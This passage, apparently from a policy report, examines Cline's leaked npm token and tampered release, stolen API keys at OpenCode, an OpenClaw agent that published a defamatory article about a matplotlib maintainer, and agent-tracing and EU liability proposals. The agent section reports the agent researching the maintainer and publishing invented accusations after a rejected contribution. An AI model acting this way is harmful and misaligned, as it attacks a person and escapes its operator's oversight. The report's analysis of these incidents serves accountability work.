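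| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan they hold working Cline tokens, and Khan passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that all the old tokens are dead |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. | Somebody uses the old npm token to publish Cline 2.3.0 |
| 3:40 a.m. | StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, detects the release |
| 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| Around 11:30 a.m. | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated and revokes the right token |

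Cline had three tokens to replace, two for the catalogues that supply code editors with extensions and one for npm. It replaced the first two correctly, but on npm it deleted the wrong token. It then checked npm's token page for its organisation, which listed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked. Cline could have caught the mistake by trying the old token, and the anonymous message had given it a specific reason to do so. It later told Khan that he had been right to doubt the replacement.

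Khan's article described the flaw to attackers, but it probably did not cause the theft, because the planted bug report and the failed releases both came before it. Cline removed the automation within half an hour once it paid attention, so acting on the January report would probably have prevented the incident. Cline called its response time "unacceptable".

### Eight hours on npm

Whoever published version 2.3.0 made only one change to the previous release, adding a command that installed the latest version of OpenClaw. Cline called the addition benign, and the command did not start OpenClaw or connect it to a model, so most of the installed copies probably never did anything. Grith objected that developers who had authorised Cline received a second agent they had "never evaluated, never configured, and never consented to". People who don't know they have OpenClaw also won't install its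 security patches. Whoever held the token could just as easily have used it to distribute a password stealer.

StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the altered version, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline's command-line version normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The attacker therefore didn't have to lure anyone, because people were already coming to npm for Cline. Automated systems must have made some of the downloads, and Microsoft's security researchers noticed only a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

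The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack did not affect Cline's editor extensions. The two tokens that Cline had replaced correctly were for the catalogues that distribute these extensions. Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installations, and many editors update extensions automatically, so Cline may have narrowly avoided a far larger attack.

StepSecurity detected the release after 14 minutes but had no power to withdraw it. Cline had that power but published a clean version only after nearly eight hours. Most of that time was night or early morning in California, where Cline is based. npm, which owns the registry, could also have removed the package without waiting for Cline, but Cline took the steps that ended the incident.

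When a maintainer deprecates a version, npm warns people who install it, but they can still get it. Publishing 2.4.0 helped more, because npm installs the latest release unless the user specifies another. Neither step changed anything on machines that already had the bad version. BeyondMachines warned that OpenClaw would remain even after a user updated Cline, so users had to find and uninstall it themselves. Some may have heard about it late, because many vulnerability scanners would have relied on OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which dates from 19 February.

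A withdrawal can affect software that is already installed if the operating system enforces it. After an attack on a different set of npm packages, OpenAI replaced the certificates macOS uses to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, once it revoked the old certificate on 12 June, macOS would block applications signed with it from launching, including installed copies. OpenAI had found no tampering with its software and announced the date in advance so that users could update. npm has no comparable control over a program after installation.

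### Updates as repair and as attack

The altered release of Cline and its replacement both reached users through the same registry, and users' machines accepted both for the same reason. Whoever controls a program's updates can repair or attack every copy that accepts them.

This makes it hard to advise users. On 9 February Khan told them to turn off automatic updates and stay on a version known to be good until Cline had dealt with the risk. Two days later Cline announced that users didn't need to do anything. Those who kept following Khan's advice avoided version 2.3.0. But refusing updates permanently is worse than accepting them, as the thousands of OpenClaw agents still without the January patch showed.

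A short delay before installing updates is a reasonable compromise. OpenClaw's automatic updates arrive at a random time between 6 and 18 hours after a release. If an attacker published a bad release and the maintainers withdrew it after eight hours, as at Cline, only about one in six of the agents that update automatically would have installed it. The delay works because companies such as StepSecurity examine new releases within minutes. It also holds back urgent fixes, so maintainers need a way to shorten it, but an attacker who controlled the release process might be able to shorten it too.

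### The keys in OpenCode Console

The October break-in at OpenCode involved keys that other companies had issued to its users. OpenCode's online service, OpenCode Console, lets a team store its keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, explains that Console adds the right key to each request, so team members can use a model without seeing the key. This is safer than sharing keys directly, but storing them in Console meant that one break-in could expose the keys of many teams.

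The intruders got in through an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. On 17 October, the day after the break-in, OpenCode emailed the 1.4 per cent of Console users whose keys may have been exposed. The number of people emailed is hard to estimate, because the 13 million or so monthly users that the company's chief executive claimed in July were for OpenCode as a whole, and most of them may never have stored a key in Console. Co-founder Dax Raad pointed out that the breach did not involve the open-source agent. No patch to the agent would have helped, and people who kept their keys only on their own machines had nothing to replace.

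A thief with a provider's key can send requests without going through OpenCode, so closing the old system could prevent further thefts but not the use of keys already stolen. FintecDaily's *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (2026) includes users' reports of $400 in charges on an Anthropic account after one night and more than $700 in a day at OpenAI. The largest reported loss was over $1,700 in a day. Raad also said that attacks on OpenCode's systems had continued for 48 hours, and confirmed that AI models had refused to help with part of his team's investigation.

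Google's automatic fraud controls stopped some of the spending. One user reported more than $1,000 of charges within hours, after which Google suspended their whole cloud account, including services unrelated to the theft. Google suspended another user's project after only about €200 of charges, according to *OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026). Google responded quickly because it did not need to hear from OpenCode first. Some users also received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenCode's email arrived.

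### Who cancelled the keys

Lydia Hallie of Anthropic announced that the company had cancelled every Claude key it suspected had leaked, according to 新智元's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026), a Chinese news report published about a day after the break-in. The cancellations protected customers who had not yet read OpenCode's email. FintecDaily reports only that some keys were revoked, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and Google did the same.

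Cancelling a key stops the thief, but it also stops the customer's own agents until they get a new one. A team with keys from three providers had to do this three times. In a checklist from the security company Safeguard, reported by Poireault, a team first checks whether OpenCode has emailed it, then lists every key ever stored in the workspace, including those other administrators added. It then has to put the new keys into every program that used the old ones and test that the old ones no longer work, a check that Cline skipped.

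Safeguard recommends creating new keys before revoking the old ones, to avoid an interruption. This is sensible if nobody has misused the old keys yet. If an account is losing hundreds of dollars overnight, Anthropic's approach of revoking first is better, because a few hours without an agent usually cost less.

Providers may also decide who bears the cost. OpenAI gave users seeking refunds their first encouraging sign, FintecDaily reports. In August, malware on some users' computers took over their logged-in Claude sessions and ran up charges. According to *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026), a machine-written OECD summary, Anthropic revoked the access, removed the stored payment methods and refunded the affected users. Anthropic had not lost the credentials in that case either, but only Anthropic could cancel the sessions.

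### Whether the thieves were copying models

OpenCode described the break-in as "related to a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which requires many answers. According to this explanation, the thieves wanted the keys so they could collect answers from leading models at other people's expense.

Engineers quoted by FintecDaily doubted that the stolen keys were used for distillation. They argued that distillation needs a steady supply of millions of question-and-answer pairs, while most stolen keys stop working after a few hundred dollars of use, when the owner notices or the account reaches a limit. They suggested that the thieves could just as well have resold the access or used it for spam. FintecDaily is not very careful with technical details, since it names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the top model the thieves used, long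 after Anthropic had replaced it.

The argument about quantity is weaker than it looks, because thieves could get a million answers of 1,000 tokens each by draining 38 accounts of $400 each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $15 per million output tokens in the spring, so those answers would cost about $15,000, excluding the cost of the questions. The argument about reliability is better, because a company training a model would not want its supply to fail every few hours. But a reseller could solve that by pooling many keys and replacing each one when it stopped working. The thieves might therefore have been resellers whose customers included a company that wanted to copy a model.

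OpenCode could not have seen the thieves' requests, which went directly to the providers. The providers could have seen them, and OpenCode was working with all three, so its explanation of the thieves' purpose may have come from them. OpenCode has not published evidence for that explanation. The doubters are right that the purpose made no difference to users, who had to replace the same keys either way.

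### Remedies for stolen credentials

The two thefts call for partly different remedies.

| Remedy | Who has to provide it | Effect on Cline's npm token | Effect on the keys in OpenCode Console |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | The issuer, and software that can renew them | A seven-day token would have expired before 17 February | Small, because the thieves used keys the same night |
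| Spending limits | The model provider, with an amount set by the customer | None | A cap on each customer's loss |
| Automatic cancellation | The issuer | Useful only if npm had learned of the theft | Fast protection, at the price of interrupted work |
| Publishing without a stored token | The registry and the maintainers | No lasting token to steal | None |

Short-lived credentials work best against a thief who waits to use them, since they may expire first. Cline removed the vulnerable automation on 9 February, so any token stolen through it was at least a week old when somebody used it on 17 February. Auth0, which sells identity software, offers a similar arrangement to operators of OpenClaw. Its add-on replaces the keys an agent keeps in a plain text file with limited tokens issued when the agent needs them. But Auth0 stores the longer-lived credentials behind those tokens, so the operator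 has to trust it to protect a collection of secrets, much as OpenCode's customers trusted Console.

A spending limit protects customers even if nobody notices the theft. A daily limit of $100 would have been ample for the Forrester analyst's agent, which cost at most $50 a day, and would have cut the worst loss reported at OpenCode from over $1,700 to about $100. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes a theft from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models before their release. METR had no way to put a limit on a key at the time, and nobody noticed the theft for weeks. METR wasn't paying for its use of the models, so no bill revealed the theft. Its staff were also used to odd errors from unreleased models, which made the signs easier to miss.

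Automatic cancellation depends on how the issuer learns of a leak. Issuers can search public code for their own keys, and Cloudflare's *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent* announces tokens in a format that scanners can recognise. Such a search would not have found keys taken from OpenCode's private system, so the providers had to rely on unusual spending or OpenCode's warning. Even when keys leak from a private system, the issuer can sometimes warn customers before the breached company does. Trend Micro's timeline of a break-in at the hosting company Vercel notes that OpenAI reportedly warned one Vercel customer of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the break-in. The customer's account is the only evidence of that warning.

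Cancelled credentials may also keep working for a while. Rankiteo's *OpenAI Codex Authentication Tokens Stolen in codexui-android npm Supply Chain Attack* mentions a finding that deleted Google keys stay active for up to 23 minutes. If that is right, a customer who deletes a Google key and tests it immediately could wrongly conclude that the deletion failed.

Maintainers can publish to npm without a stored token, the kind of credential stolen from Cline. GitHub confirms to npm that a particular project's release job is running, and npm gives that job short-lived permission to publish. Cline said after the attack that it had updated its npm publishing to support this method, but BeyondMachines describes it as the way Cline normally published already. If so, the method had not protected Cline, because the old token still worked. Maintainers who switch also need to cancel their stored tokens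 or set the registry to reject them.

Even then, an attacker who can run code inside the release job can publish while the job is running. Khan's method let an attacker run code inside Cline's nightly release job. Cline blocked this method separately by stopping its release jobs from reusing files that other automated jobs could have altered.

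## The OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a software maintainer

The intruders at Cline and OpenCode used stolen credentials. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent used only its own accounts to harm a stranger, and its software worked as designed, so there was no stolen key to revoke or flaw to patch.

### A rejected contribution to matplotlib

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. He described the incident in four blog posts, beginning on 12 February with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). An account called MJ Rathbun had proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Willison noted that the code was clearly AI-generated, and the account's profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which suggested that it was an OpenClaw agent. Matplotlib requires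 a human who understands the code to take responsibility for each contribution, so Shambaugh rejected the change.

The agent then published an article of roughly 1,100 words about him on its own website. The agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. The article combined this material with invented details to portray him as a hypocrite who feared competition from AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable".

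Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives ordinary reasons for the rejection. The project had set the task aside for beginners, and he had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to do it himself. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone. Many people who read the agent's article before other accounts believed it. Shambaugh roughly estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

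In his third post on The Shamblog, the maintainer used the account's public activity to work out when the agent was active. It worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the article attacking him 8 hours in. It posted an apology in the same period, then kept submitting code to other projects.

### The operator's account

Six days after the article appeared, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's fourth post, which the AI Incident Database reprints, quotes from the operator's statement. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator had told it to set its own schedule for finding projects, fixing bugs, answering comments and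 blogging about all of it. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

In a statement, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it was published. The operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably meaning "did not". When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". The operator didn't explain in the statement why the agent kept running for six more days. The apology to Shambaugh, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

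The operator also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. OpenClaw's default version contains instructions to be helpful, have opinions and be resourceful before asking for help. This agent's version described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, to push back against bullying and to champion free speech. "The Only Real Rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information; "everything else is fair game". The file contained no order to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's training. Shambaugh thought the most remarkable thing about the file was how ordinary it was.

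### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator's instruction or approval. He estimates a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

As evidence for the first explanation, he points out that the agent researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have. It also apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling. The operator's statement, with its spelling mistakes and wandering argument, reads differently from the agent's posts. Against this, the operator is anonymous, could have sent the agent a message at any time, and may have invented the personality file. No outsider has seen the agent's logs.

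The 59-hour stretch is good evidence that a program was running the account, but weak evidence about who chose the target, because the timetable would look the same if the operator had typed a single sentence suggesting the article.

It is also unclear who wrote the combative lines in the file. OpenClaw's default text invites the agent to update its own personality, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech appeared. The agent spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for agents, and may have picked up some of its tone there. But the misspelling in "Your a scientific programming God!" looks human. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote several lines and the agent added or changed others.

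He argues that the agent's degree of autonomy makes little difference to the rest of us, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is true for the victims, but the degree of autonomy matters for prevention. A framework that made the operator approve each change to the file might have prevented the attack if the agent's personality drifted, but it would not have helped if the operator ordered the attack.

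### Who could have stopped it

In his first post, Shambaugh wrote that there is "no central actor in control of these agents" who can shut them down. He was right that nobody could shut them all down, but this agent depended on several companies, and each could have stopped at least part of what it was doing.

OpenClaw's maintainers could see the least, because the framework keeps its data on the user's machine (*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, 2026). They could have written a more cautious default personality or required approval before an agent publishes anything. But a new default would not have replaced a personality file the operator had already customised, and someone who tells an agent "dont ask me" would probably have switched the approvals off. Shambaugh's posts mention no action by the maintainers.

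The model providers could see more. Each request carries the personality file and the conversation so far, so the provider whose model wrote the article probably received the rejection, at least some of the research on Shambaugh and the instruction not to stand down together. The model could have refused to write the article, but evidently did not. The operator switched between several models from different companies, and Shambaugh concluded that no one company had the full picture. That may be true of the agent's activity as a whole, but it is less convincing for the hours around the attack.

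Shambaugh wrote that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an article if someone asked on their websites. One reader tested this by asking ChatGPT for a similar piece without revealing the purpose, and got a fierce essay calling the rejection of AI-written code "insecurity masquerading as policy". But the essay named nobody, and another reader replied that Shambaugh meant a safeguard against searching for damaging information about a particular person. A provider could train its models to be wary of that, but looking up a maintainer's past work is also a normal part of contributing to a project. Cancelling the operator's account would have done little, since the agent already used other companies' models.

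Strangers may have tried to interrupt the agent by filling its GitHub pages with text meant to trigger refusals in Anthropic's models. Two readers suggested this to explain why chatbots' safety filters often ended the conversation when Shambaugh asked them to research his case. Shambaugh thought the sensitive subject was the cause, and nobody has confirmed the readers' account. If they are right, the text could have interrupted the agent only while it was using one of Anthropic's models, and it also hindered Shambaugh's own research.

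The company that hosted the agent's server could have disconnected it, but had little reason to. It would have seen a customer's machine exchanging encrypted traffic with GitHub and some model providers, as many programmers' machines do. Shambaugh couldn't complain to the host because he couldn't identify it. The agent reached him through GitHub, so only GitHub could see the agent's network address.

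That made GitHub the outsider best placed to act. It hosted the agent's account, code and comments, as well as the website with the article. GitHub could have stopped all of these at once by closing the account, though the agent could still have published elsewhere. GitHub could also have removed only the article. Matplotlib's maintainers could only turn the agent away from their own project.

GitHub's current terms of service bar automated programs from registering accounts. They allow a "machine account" if a human sets it up, supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what it does. The human doesn't have to give a real name. GitHub may remove content that breaks the law or its own policies. These terms took effect on 27 April and may differ from those in force in February.

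GitHub would have had a harder time deciding whether the article broke those policies. People often write angry posts about maintainers, and this one mixed opinion about a public decision with false claims about a private person. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted a public record of what had happened. He doesn't mention GitHub taking any action against the account in his posts.

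The operator had by far the most control over the agent but was the last to use it. A comment from the agent's account contained the question, "What can an operator actually do to an autonomous agent" beyond adding a note to its prompt? The operator could have read posts before publication, taken away the agent's GitHub login, or stopped the program at any time. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive around 19 February. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the virtual machine and the rented server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". The deletion ended the agent but also destroyed the logs that might have shown who decided on the attack. It would not have removed the article, which was on GitHub's servers.

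### Holding the operator liable

Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and for platforms to be required to enforce them. He contrasted his own case with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, whose article on the story included quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article and the reporter apologised under his own name, whereas readers did not know whom to blame for MJ Rathbun's actions.

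Srinivasan (2026), writing for a Berkeley law journal's blog, explains that since 1 January California has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that it caused the harm autonomously. The Rathbun operator's account comes close to that argument. Even where that argument is barred, Shambaugh would have to find out whom to sue and then prove the rest of a defamation claim.

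In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) drew up 20 questions for detecting conditions under which nobody can be held to account. They applied the questions to OpenClaw using this case and found 17 of the 20 conditions. One of these, which they call inverted anthropomorphism, was that the agent had a human identity while its operator had no visible one. A reader of Shambaugh's searched for the profile picture and discovered that the identity was borrowed from Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943.

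Nguyen and colleagues argue that no amount of effort can produce accountability while such an arrangement lasts. That seems too strong in this case. GitHub probably had an email address, and the server's host and the model providers presumably had a paying customer. A court could have ordered any of them to disclose what they knew. The claim is closer to true for a victim who can't afford a lawyer, or for one of several hundred victims whose cases reach the same court at once.

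### Tracing an agent through its model provider

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) accepts that investigators can solve individual cases with existing methods, but argues that those methods are too slow for the number of incidents agents will cause. A victim can see what an agent does but not which model account is behind it, while the model provider can see the account but doesn't know what happened outside its own systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the company had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the provider from the attacker's traffic and ask it to intervene.

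They propose planting a distinctive marker where the agent will read it. In the Rathbun case, an investigator could have commented on one of the agent's code requests and included an invented reference number. The agent regularly checked GitHub for mentions, so the framework would probably have passed the comment to whichever model the agent was using. The investigator would then have given the number and the time to each likely provider, and one of them should have found the number in its logs, next to a customer's account. Switching providers would not have protected the operator, because only one company needed to find a match.

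In their tests, such markers identified the right session almost every time if the operator wasn't trying to hide. A malicious operator could remove a reference number by running a program that rewrites incoming text before it reaches the model. For these cases, the researchers use features the agent needs to do its job, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. If the operator strips those out, the agent can no longer respond sensibly.

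The method depends on the provider keeping logs, so it would fail where a provider really stores nothing. It can't trace an agent whose model runs on the operator's own machine, and if the operator bought access from a reseller, the trace leads only to the reseller. It could also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues therefore limit requests to authorised bodies, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, and want providers to keep a record of each request. A harassed individual would have to persuade one of these bodies to act.

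### How an agent identifier would work

An identifier would connect the agent to a person before anything went wrong. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls this "thin" identity and compares it to the checks banks make on their customers. The paper also argues for "thick" identity, which would distinguish one agent from another so that the law could penalise an agent directly, for instance by taking its funds. Shambaugh needed the agent's thin identity and didn't have it. Penalising the agent, MJ Rathbun, would have had little effect, since it had no known funds and its operator could delete it.

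Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a detailed design for registering agents, from a workshop of 25 specialists in August. An operator registers an agent with an independent registry and proves who they are. The registry issues a pseudonymous identifier, which the agent presents to websites and other services. Like a car's licence plate, the identifier doesn't reveal the operator's name, but the registry can look the operator up. The workshop's identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means each service gets a different one, so two services can't compare records to track an agent.

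A service could ignore the identifier, check only that one exists, or also ask for details such as which model the agent uses and what its owner has authorised it to do. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive details and release them only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. The requirements would rise with the risk, so an agent opening a bank account would have to disclose more than an agent posting a comment.

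Traceable identity would require several parties to cooperate. Under that principle in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), model developers supply verifiable information about the model, agent developers build the system that issues credentials, and whoever deploys the agent manages the credentials. For OpenClaw, the maintainers would write the code and each operator would decide whether to use it.

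With such an identifier, Shambaugh could have sent a complaint through the registry on the first day. But the operator already knew about the angry reactions and left the agent running, so a complaint alone might have changed nothing. The identifier would have helped mainly by making a lawsuit a credible threat, or by letting GitHub block everything registered to the same person.

### Evasion and privacy

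An operator who wants to stay anonymous has little reason to register. The workshop's plan needs no new law and could begin with voluntary adoption, but Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption of their own scheme would not be enough. Even if GitHub required identifiers for machine accounts, an operator could have the agent use an ordinary account and pass as a person. To prevent this, GitHub would have to make everyone prove that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this burden, but their proposal doesn't remove it.

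Agents are also easy to copy. Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned all the agents on Moltbook, an average of 88 each, and that one agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts there. A registry would have to track every copy, because otherwise the owner of a banned agent could start another.

The privacy objection is more serious, because it applies even if the system works. A registry that can name every agent's owner could expose much of what those people do online, and a thief or a government could misuse it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which describes an identity layer for agents in China, defends splitting the knowledge of who is behind an agent between parties. The design builds on an identity service run by China's Ministry of Public Security. Its defenders concede the privacy risks but say it at least makes compelled disclosure auditable. An audit can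 show afterwards that officials demanded a name, but it doesn't stop them from doing so.

Shambaugh had found a few clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive. That concern is a good reason to keep owners' names from the public and to let a victim get a response without learning who the owner is.

Lawmakers have so far focused on companies that offer agents to consumers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and certify that they meet privacy and security duties. Someone running free software on a rented server might not count as a provider. The bill would also require the platforms it covers to let registered agents in, while Shambaugh wants platforms to police them.

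The size of the problem is hard to judge. In November the researcher Matias (2026) was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment. Until someone collects them, a national registry seems excessive for one well-documented case.

GitHub could get much of the benefit under its existing rules by forwarding a complaint about a machine account to the email address of the human responsible, and suspending the account if nobody replied within a day. The victim would not learn the operator's name, and an operator who had given a false address would lose the account. MJ Rathbun's operator might have replied and left the agent running, but GitHub would then have known that a person had chosen to do so.

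## What EU law and a voluntary framework require of each party

GitHub wrote its own rules for machine accounts, and OpenClaw's maintainers set their own deadlines for security fixes. The European Union is making some of these choices legal duties. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm from defective products, and the AI Act regulates AI models and the systems people build on them.

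Most of the duties have not taken effect yet. These were the dates in force in early December 2026:

| Law | What applies | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, security updates and most other duties | From 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Liability without proof of fault, including for software | Products marketed after 8 December 2026 |
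| AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type |

*EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a September summary by the law firm Orrick, confirms both dates for that Act. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the liability date from 9 to 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the original wording, "after 9 December 2026".

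### Manufacturers, stewards and contributors

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to software and hardware supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity. Supplying free software can still count as commercial, for instance if a company uses it to sell other services. The manufacturer has the heaviest duties, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name.

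The Act places no duties on volunteers or companies that contribute code, such as a fix, to an open-source project they are not responsible for.

The open-source steward falls between these two. It is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. A steward must be a legal person, not an individual, so Steinberger could not have been one in January 2026, when OpenClaw was still his personal project.

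The OpenClaw Foundation, by contrast, fits the definition well. It has paid staff and governs the project, which the Act's preamble counts as sustained support. The preamble also treats software as intended for commercial use if companies that build it into their products regularly contribute to it or fund it. NVIDIA and Tencent sell or distribute versions of OpenClaw and have supplied engineers.

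The Foundation would become a manufacturer if it started making money from the framework. According to Open Source For You, a trade magazine, the European Commission's guidance counts paid enterprise editions as commercial activity. Donations from OpenAI do not by themselves make the Foundation a manufacturer, as long as its rules commit any surplus to non-profit aims. Requiring users to provide personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility could also make a project commercial, but operators can turn off OpenClaw's daily update check.

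OpenAI's position is less clear, but the money and staff it provides might make it a second steward. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the guidance does not exempt organisations that give only incidental support, but OpenAI's support is more than incidental. The Eclipse Foundation's *Update to the Stewards white paper*, which draws on an earlier draft of the guidance, treats steward status as something to decide project by project and allows for dual roles. A company could therefore be both a steward of OpenClaw and the manufacturer of its own agent.

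Registries such as ClawHub and npm have few duties under the Act, because hosting software in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it commercially. People who publish free skills usually have no duties. Someone who sells a skill might be a manufacturer. However, the Act defines software as computer code, and some skills contain only plain-language instructions, so it is unclear whether those skills legally count as software.

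### Reporting duties since September

A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product now has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. All three go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first two deadlines are the same for a severe incident, such as malicious code getting into the product, but the final report is due a month after the second notification. These duties also cover products that were already on the market (Jones Day, 2026).

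The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used a flaw, so OpenClaw's hundreds of security advisories would not each have required a report. According to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, the time limit for reporting starts once an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty. ENISA's reporting platform doesn't record that moment, so manufacturers need their own evidence of when they knew.

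The manufacturer must also tell affected users what happened and how they can protect themselves. If the manufacturer is slow, the response team may tell them instead. These warnings could help with a problem like Cline's tampered release, though each user would still have to update or uninstall the program.

Stewards have a narrower duty. They must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, and severe incidents only if these affect systems they provide for development, such as a server that builds releases. The start date of this duty is unsettled. The Act brings forward only the article on manufacturers' reporting to September 2026. The stewards' duty is in a separate article that refers back to that one, so the literal wording points to December 2027. Sorena's *FAQ item index*, a compliance guide, treats the duty as starting in September 2026 for stewards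 too. A steward loses little by reporting early, since the Act allows voluntary reports.

### Security updates from December 2027

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay throughout a product's support period, which lasts at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years. Manufacturers must release security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible, and must publish information about a vulnerability once its fix is available.

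Products must also have secure default settings. Where applicable, automatic security updates must be on by default, and users must be able to postpone them or turn them off.

A company selling OpenClaw in the EU would have trouble complying with the Act if it kept the current defaults, which leave automatic updates and the sandbox off, or if it held security fixes back for a large release like version 2.0. These requirements don't bind the Foundation if it is a steward. It would instead need a documented policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and it would have to cooperate with the authorities. Stewards cannot be fined under the Act, but manufacturers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

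The duty to turn on automatic updates therefore falls on a commercial packager, not on the updater's developers. OpenClaw's licence lets a packager change the default in its own version. NVIDIA could do this for NemoClaw, assuming it supplies NemoClaw commercially. Someone who installs OpenClaw directly from the project would not get this protection.

A manufacturer must also take care in choosing components, including free ones. It might look at a component's record of security updates, check it for known flaws or test it. If the manufacturer finds a flaw, it has to tell the component's maintainers, fix the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written. The maintainers don't have to accept that fix, just as MCP's maintainers didn't have to accept OX Security's proposals.

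The update duty does not apply to products placed on the market before December 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. A security fix normally does not count as a substantial modification, but a new feature can. An agent whose packager follows OpenClaw's rapid releases would probably lose the exemption within months, while one abandoned by its seller would keep it. The Act will therefore give the least protection to old, neglected installations like those SecurityScorecard found in February.

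### Compensation for missing updates

A fine goes to the state, so it doesn't compensate the person whose agent an attacker took over. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853*, lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless, though they must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. It expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and treats software developers as manufacturers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*).

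A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update, but generally not if it supplied the update and the owner did not install it. If a company had sold OpenClaw commercially under these rules, the January patch would have given it a good defence against most claims from people still running the old version. Those people might reply that the product was defective because automatic updates were off, a setting the manufacturer controlled. No court has yet decided this under the new rules.

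The Directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply on a non-commercial basis. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, adds that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. If a company builds free software into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteers who wrote the software, is liable for defects in it. The company also cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. The disclaimer in an MIT licence therefore would not protect the company, and the original maintainers may not need it because of the exemption.

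The Directive's biggest limitation for agents is the kind of damage it covers. People, but not companies, can claim compensation for death and injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. A breach of privacy is not enough by itself, so a person probably has no claim if an agent sends their photographs to a stranger, though they may have one if it deletes them.

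### The AI Act's three roles

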